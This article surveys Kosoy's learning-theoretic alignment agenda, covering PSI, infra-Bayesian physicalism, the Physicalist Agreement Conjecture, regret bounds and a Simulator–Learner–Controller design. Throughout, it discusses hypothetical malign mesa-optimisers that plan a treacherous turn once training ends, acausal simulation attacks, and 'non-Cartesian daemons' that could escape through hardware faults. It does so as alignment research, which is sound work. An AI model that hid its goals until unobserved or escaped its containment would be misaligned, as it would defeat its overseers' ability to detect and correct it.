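A full write-up of the repair gives proofs for finite sets of computational universes and physical states. Ogren thanks Cole Wyeth for comments on a draft and credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics and many rounds of feedback. Readers can check the proofs, but the article is therefore not an independent verification.

It largely removes the drawback of the first option, since humans can now be physicalist agents without accepting that more computation is always better. It also allows other ways of weighing a person's copies, whereas the 2021 translation counted only the best-off copy. But it does not settle whether humans are physicalist agents, which matters because the conjecture that an AI and its user will reach similar beliefs from shared evidence applies only to physicalist agents.

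### How much of the protocol is formal

With monotonicity resolved, Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Researchers still have to define regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible and prove regret bounds. Ogren also proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy, which would increase confidence in the present definition or lead to a better one.

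Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning for such agents. Because of traps, she does not expect an agent to be able to learn every fact about the physical universe, so it relies on its prior there. It can learn about computable mathematics by running programs. Her design has three parts:

- The Simulator is a computer that runs experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans.
- The Learner chooses the experiments and uses the results to write a program.
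- The Controller runs that program and interacts with the world.

The agent counts as learning if its regret falls to zero as its computing resources grow, whichever of its hypotheses about mathematics is true. The definition counts the effects of the program that the Controller runs, but it deliberately ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator, including mindcrime, because learning requires unlimited experiments. Kosoy lists several open questions about the definition, and the sketch contains no proof that any algorithm satisfies it.

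Other work has extended the framework in ways that PSI would need. Gergely Szűcs has written an article on interpreting quantum mechanics with infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy has proposed a mathematical structure for defining the bridge transform over infinitely many programs. She has since renamed the framework Formal Computational Realism, because that name is closer to the terminology of academic philosophy. PSI is now called Computational Superimitation.

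These results make PSI's notion of a hypothesis more precise, but they do not define its agent detector, its test for the user or its rule for inferring utility in physicalist terms. Under the plan in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the first toy models might assume only that the AI's calculations are computable, or not even that, and later ones would limit its memory and running time. Kosoy expects that only a model developed after these could conceivably be built, perhaps by people with a century to work on it and no competition from other AI research. Speaking for CORAL, she has said she hopes people will eventually build a superintelligent AI based on this protocol or a successor, but only once the theory is far more developed and researchers have extensively tested its assumptions.

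## What became of subsystem alignment, 2018–2026

Kosoy treats subsystem alignment mainly as a problem about the AI's beliefs. The unwanted optimiser that a search might create becomes a hypothesis containing a malign agent, and the remedy is to give the AI beliefs close to the user's. This version of the 2018 problem omits the balance of power between an agent's parts and postpones the question of what might arise inside the algorithm that a real machine would run.

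Kosoy's statements about subsystem alignment seem to conflict. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* does not include it among the five key problems, and the list mentions mesa-optimisers only as something that descriptive agent theory could study. Yet she also writes that PSI is the only protocol with "a story for robust inner alignment", and is most confident of this if the story must include a plan for formalising it. Inner alignment means that an optimiser produced by training pursues the goal its designers trained it for. She doesn't compare PSI with particular rivals on this point, so the claim depends on the argument behind it.

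The two statements are consistent because the five problems start from AIXI. AIXI has no parts with separate jobs, so most of the 2018 problem cannot arise in it. Arbitrary programs enter its formula only in the sum over possible worlds. If one of those programs contains an agent, AIXI's predictions, and therefore its actions, may depend on what that agent does. In a theory that starts from AIXI, inner misalignment therefore first appears as a problem about the prior.

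### A rogue optimiser as a hypothesis

Kosoy begins with the usual account of inner misalignment, in which training produces a model that is itself a malign agent. In learning theory, the models that an algorithm might produce make up its hypothesis class, so a malign mesa-optimiser is a hypothesis that contains a malign agent. An AI that relies on this hypothesis may do what the agent wants.

Criterion A requires the AI to maximise the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs. Kosoy calls the utility requirement axiological alignment, which is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. She calls the belief requirement epistemic alignment and argues that it implies inner alignment, because an AI whose beliefs were close enough to the user's would not come to rely on a hypothesis that the user would reject.

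Suppose the true hypothesis and a malign one make identical predictions until a decisive moment. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they predict it differently, so the odds stay at their prior values until then. If the user's prior favours the truth by 999 to 1 and the AI's favours the malign hypothesis by 999 to 1, both will still hold those odds after years of shared observations, and the outcome will depend on the AI's prior.

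The malign hypothesis in this example behaves like a mesa-optimiser planning a treacherous turn. MIRI considered testing for such a turn by repeatedly faking the end of training, so that a system could never tell whether training had really ended, but expected this to work poorly. Machine learning usually aims for good average performance, which one error in a million steps hardly affects, but a hidden optimiser can make that error where it does the most damage. Designers cannot fix this by telling the system which steps matter, because the test only works if the system cannot identify them.

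Under Kosoy's remedy, if the prior gives the hidden agent's hypothesis very little weight, the agent has little influence on the AI's decisions, even if the agent knows exactly when training ends.

The translation suits an AI's model of the world, where an unwanted optimiser could do the most harm through its predictions. It suits other products of search less well. For example, the dough-kneading optimiser in the 2018 pizza example is a way of acting and need not be a belief about the world. A system trained directly to choose good actions could contain such an optimiser without having any hypothesis that describes it. This cannot happen in PSI's specification, because the AI calculates the expected utility of every policy instead of searching for one that performs well in training.

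### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

To show that PSI would give the AI suitable beliefs, Kosoy relies on an informal claim she calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. The conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. In PSI, the two agents are the AI and its user.

Kosoy uses "beliefs" loosely here and means that the two agents will agree in a behavioural sense. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no real update rule, so an agent's beliefs after seeing evidence are not well defined in general.

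Cartesian agents do not satisfy the conjecture. Two of them can have priors with the same wording but different meanings, because each prior refers to its owner's actions and observations. In Kosoy's example, Alice is very influential and Bob is not, so simulators who carry out the acausal attack have much more reason to imitate Alice's experiences than Bob's.

Suppose a simulation hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the ordinary explanation of what Alice sees, while Bob's best simulation hypothesis is 10 bits longer than the ordinary explanation of what he sees. Alice favours the simulation by about a million to one, and Bob favours the ordinary explanation by about a thousand to one. Even if Bob came to believe in simulators, they would often be different from Alice's and have some reason to be interested in him. An AI that will make important decisions is in Alice's position, and its user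 is in Bob's.

If Alice and Bob are physicalist agents, the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that in a universe called A, simulators imitate Alice's experiences in order to influence her.
2. Alice observes Bob closely, so a convincing simulation has to include what Bob does. The simulators therefore have to simulate Bob too.
3. In a computationalist framework, Bob exists wherever the universe runs his program. If A is the real universe, Bob expects to have the experiences of the simulated Bob, even though the simulators created him for Alice's sake.
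4. The hypothesis that A is real describes a universe, without bridge rules for either agent, so it is about equally simple for both. They give it similar credence.

This argument removes one important source of disagreement, but a proof of the conjecture would have to cover every other hypothesis on which the agents might differ. The argument also does not show that their shared belief would be true, since Alice and Bob might both be confident that they live in A and be wrong. Criterion A allows this because it judges the AI by the user's beliefs, accurate or not.

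A rough model of the user could also undermine this argument. If a low-fidelity simulation of Bob were good enough to fool Alice but too crude for Bob to identify as himself, Alice would take A seriously and Bob would not. Kosoy questions whether such a simulation could fool Alice. If it could, she would fall back on an agent detector that accepts low-fidelity simulations.

The fallback helps the AI find a user but may not restore agreement. With a more permissive detector, the AI would find someone like Bob in A and act on that person's goals. The real Bob would still consider A very unlikely, so the AI might sacrifice things he wants in the universe he believes in for the sake of A.

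#### What the conjecture assumes about the user

The conjecture applies only if the user is a physicalist agent, which remains an open question. The user's prior must also resemble the one that designers give the AI. Kosoy presumes that the two will differ roughly as Solomonoff priors do when they use different universal computers, and hopes that translating between those computers will not be too complicated. If a 10-bit program can translate in either direction, the priors' weights for any hypothesis differ by a factor of at most about a thousand, but if the translation takes 100 bits, the factor can be as large as about 10^30.

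In a setting without traps, evidence can overcome such differences between priors. If each observation is twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under its rival, 10 observations overcome a thousandfold difference in prior probability, and about 100 overcome a factor of 10^30. When traps are possible, the AI may make an irreversible mistake before it has seen enough evidence. Kosoy accepts that the difference matters in this case, though perhaps not critically, and suggests that PSI might need to make stronger use of the prior it infers for the user.

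Requiring the agents to share most of their evidence also conflicts somewhat with the AI's purpose. Kosoy attributes the AI's advantage partly to evidence the user lacks, and she would like the AI to run computations the user cannot. The larger these advantages are, the less evidence the AI and the user share. It might be enough for the AI to reach the conclusions the user would reach from the AI's evidence, but this is a different claim from the conjecture and would need its own argument.

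### Programs that escape

An AI may have to run a program to find out what it does, and running it can be dangerous. In Kosoy's example, a metacognitive agent is certain that running a program never has side effects, so it might simulate a malign agent. The malign agent could then escape, for instance by exploiting a hardware fault. Kosoy calls this a non-Cartesian daemon.

She attributes the daemon to epistemic misalignment, because the AI's prior contains a dogma the user would not endorse. An agent that assigns side effects zero probability cannot learn otherwise, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the strength of the evidence and the result is still zero. It could see program after program interfere with its memory and still expect the next one to be harmless.

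A non-Cartesian daemon runs on the AI's hardware and can affect the world physically, unlike the simulators in an acausal attack. It is the closest equivalent in Kosoy's work to the problem Demski and Garrabrant described, in which a computation inside an agent pursues its own goals.

An AI with correct beliefs about side effects would be more careful, but it would still need to recognise dangerous programs before running them, and no general procedure can determine in advance what an arbitrary program will do. Kosoy suggests slightly randomising the code, and also shaping the prior to allow for side effects. She warns that shaping the prior this way might make the AI less capable, and that researchers might eventually prove that any solution has a significant drawback.

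### Measuring agency inside a system

Another approach would be to look for unwanted agents directly. A measure such as ADAM could in principle score the agency of one component of an AI from its policy and identify its probable goal. MIRI used evolution as an example of how such agents can arise by accident. Evolution favours organisms that reproduce, but it has produced intelligent ones that want many other things. Some of these organisms now understand evolution and occasionally manipulate it.

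ADAM already implies a limit on a trained policy's agency score. The score cannot exceed the policy's Kolmogorov complexity, and a deterministic training process cannot produce a policy much more complex than its code and data combined. If a deterministic 10,000-bit program trains a policy on a million bits of data, the policy's agency score is at most about 1,010,000 bits.

This limit provides little practical reassurance. Modern systems learn from far more data than that, and ADAM in its present form can give a low score to a powerful optimiser with a short program. Kosoy's conjecture that most random policies have little agency doesn't help much either, because training selects policies for good performance rather than at random, and this may favour agents.

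PSI uses the agent detector to find the user under each hypothesis and does nothing further with the other agents. It does not use the agency measure to inspect the AI's parts. But a physicalist hypothesis can describe the AI's own hardware, so the detector might find an optimiser there. If that optimiser also passed the causal-loop test, the AI would find two users under the true hypothesis and discard that hypothesis. The 2023 specification leaves open whether a part of the AI could pass this test.

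### From a specification to an algorithm

PSI specifies what the AI should optimise but gives no algorithm for doing so. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy expects researchers to begin describing a feasible algorithm only after substantial further progress on the foundations.

This gap matters because subsystem alignment was largely a problem about algorithms. A real machine would have to search for good models and plans without examining them all, and the search might return an optimiser. That optimiser would come from the approximation and might not correspond to any hypothesis in the prior, so choosing a good prior would not be enough to limit its influence.

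MIRI gave a related warning about designs that stop being safe when they become less precise, such as a system that is safe if it learns human values very accurately but becomes more misaligned as the approximation gets worse. PSI could be such a system. A proof that the ideal version satisfies Criterion A would not show how much accuracy an approximate version could lose before it became dangerous.

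#### Soto's objection and Kosoy's reply

Soto's main worry about PreDCA was that designers would still have to prune a vast space of hypotheses, even if every mesa-optimiser turned out to be an acausal attacker.

Kosoy replied that she would not describe her plan as pruning. She wanted an algorithm with known theoretical guarantees, such as a regret bound for a particular prior. She believed that deep learning has guarantees, but that nobody knows what they are. Researchers could discover those guarantees and modify deep learning until it has the ones they want, or they could invent a different algorithm. She expected either to be difficult but was cautiously optimistic, partly because an algorithm is easier to look for when researchers know exactly which mathematical property it needs.

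A strong enough regret bound would protect against inner optimisers without anyone having to find them. Suppose utility ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers prove that a randomised training algorithm has an expected regret of at most 0.01. If a certain kind of hidden optimiser would lower the user's expected utility by 0.5, the probability that training produces one can be at most 2 per cent, because a higher probability would push the expected regret above 0.01.

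Such a bound would also address rare but disastrous errors, because regret takes into account how severe an error is, whereas an average error rate only measures how often errors occur. MIRI had already connected research on avoiding traps with aligning mesa-optimisers. Kosoy's 2019 theorem on delegation is an example of that research, but it covers only a small, finite set of possibilities. Researchers do not yet have a suitable bound for a rich prior with traps. Such a bound would also have to account for the side effects of the algorithm's own computations, or a non-Cartesian daemon could do harm that the bound did not include.

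Kosoy's reply changes the task Soto described. The designers would have to find a feasible algorithm and prove that it has the right property, rather than recognise every attacker. Soto's objection still applies to any algorithm that lacks such a proof.

#### Deep learning as the algorithm

Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning methods, including the transformers behind today's language models, already learn with something like the rich but tractable prior she is looking for. A rigorous theory of deep learning might reveal what that prior is. She gives this research low priority because many academics already work on it and because major breakthroughs might make AI systems more powerful.

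If she is right about deep learning, existing systems have an implicit prior that nobody can write down. Without the missing theory, researchers could not check whether that prior is close enough to a user's beliefs, so they could not establish epistemic alignment.

Kosoy also leaves open how closely a finished AI would follow the formal model. Engineers might use an algorithm with proven guarantees and formally verify the code, or they might use one loosely based on the model and argue convincingly that the differences do not matter. In the second case, they would need to explain why the algorithm had not produced an optimiser with other goals, which is much the same problem Demski and Garrabrant posed in 2018.

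### The Simulator, Learner and Controller

In a shortform post written after the 2021 article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy sketched a design that divides an agent into a Simulator, a Learner and a Controller. The Learner works with the Simulator during training and writes the program that the Controller runs during deployment.

The design somewhat resembles the crude agent of 2018, which had one subsystem for beliefs and another for action. It also avoids a problem Manheim raised in a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's post, that a search for the truth can damage an agent's goals. For example, a self-driving car may not know whether hitting pedestrians at 35 miles per hour injures or kills them, but it should not collect data to find out. The Learner experiments on the Simulator, so it can explore such possibilities without trying them in the world.

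However, Kosoy's definition does not address possible conflicts between the modules' goals. The Simulator and the Controller are universal computers that run the programs they receive. The Learner depends on the Simulator for accurate reports, and the agent depends on the Controller to connect it to the world. Kosoy ensures that both are reliable by applying the agent's policy only to copies of the Learner that are connected to a genuine Simulator and Controller. This protects the agent from false inputs but does not align the modules with one another.

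Unwanted goals could still enter through the programs the modules run. Kosoy considers whether the side effects her definition ignores might produce non-Cartesian daemons. During training, the algorithm receives no observations from the outside world, so she thinks anything inside it is unlikely to learn how to carry out a cyberattack. During deployment, any danger would come from what the Controller's program does, and the Learner takes this into account when it chooses the program. She adds that designers could let the agent modify itself to become safer, though this would probably require a carefully shaped prior.

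Kosoy's argument about training is an argument for containment, and it depends on how much a program can work out without observing anything. The agent starts with a prior about the physical universe, and she intends the Simulator to run rough simulations of possible plans, so a capable program might infer something useful about its surroundings. Her argument about deployment is stronger, but it assumes that the Learner does its job well. That remains unproved, and the Learner is the product of whatever training method its designers use.

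### Parts of unequal power

MIRI advised in 2018 that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on being able to outsmart them, unless its designers have a strong account of why it always can. Kosoy's treatment of malign hypotheses follows this advice, because an AI that gives a hypothesis almost no weight does not have to outwit the agent inside it, however intelligent that agent is. The difficulty returns if the AI has to simulate the agent before it can judge the hypothesis.

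PSI has no counterpart to robustness to relative scale among the AI's own parts. The specification describes a single maximiser, so by definition it satisfies the 2018 ideal of a unified system that does not work against itself. The three-module design does have parts, and it allows the computing resources for both training and deployment to grow. But it includes no condition that keeps the agent safe if one module becomes much more capable than another.

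The problem of subgoals has a loose counterpart in Kosoy's research on priors. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes compositional polytope-MDPs, a language for building complicated hypotheses out of simpler ones. The language has one operation for combining parts that do not interact and another for arranging processes in a hierarchy of time scales. Kosoy thinks this hierarchy could formalise instrumental values, which are things an agent wants because they help it achieve something else, such as stairs for someone building a house.

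An agent can find the best policy for a world described in this language in time polynomial in the length of the description. If the same were true of realistic worlds, one planner might handle both the house and the stairs, without creating a separate stair-builder that could work against it. But the language only describes how a task divides into parts. If the agent delegated the stairs to a capable subsystem, it would still need a way to make that subsystem pursue what is good for the house. In her later review of the agenda, Kosoy reported some interesting preliminary results on languages of this kind but said the problem was still very much open.
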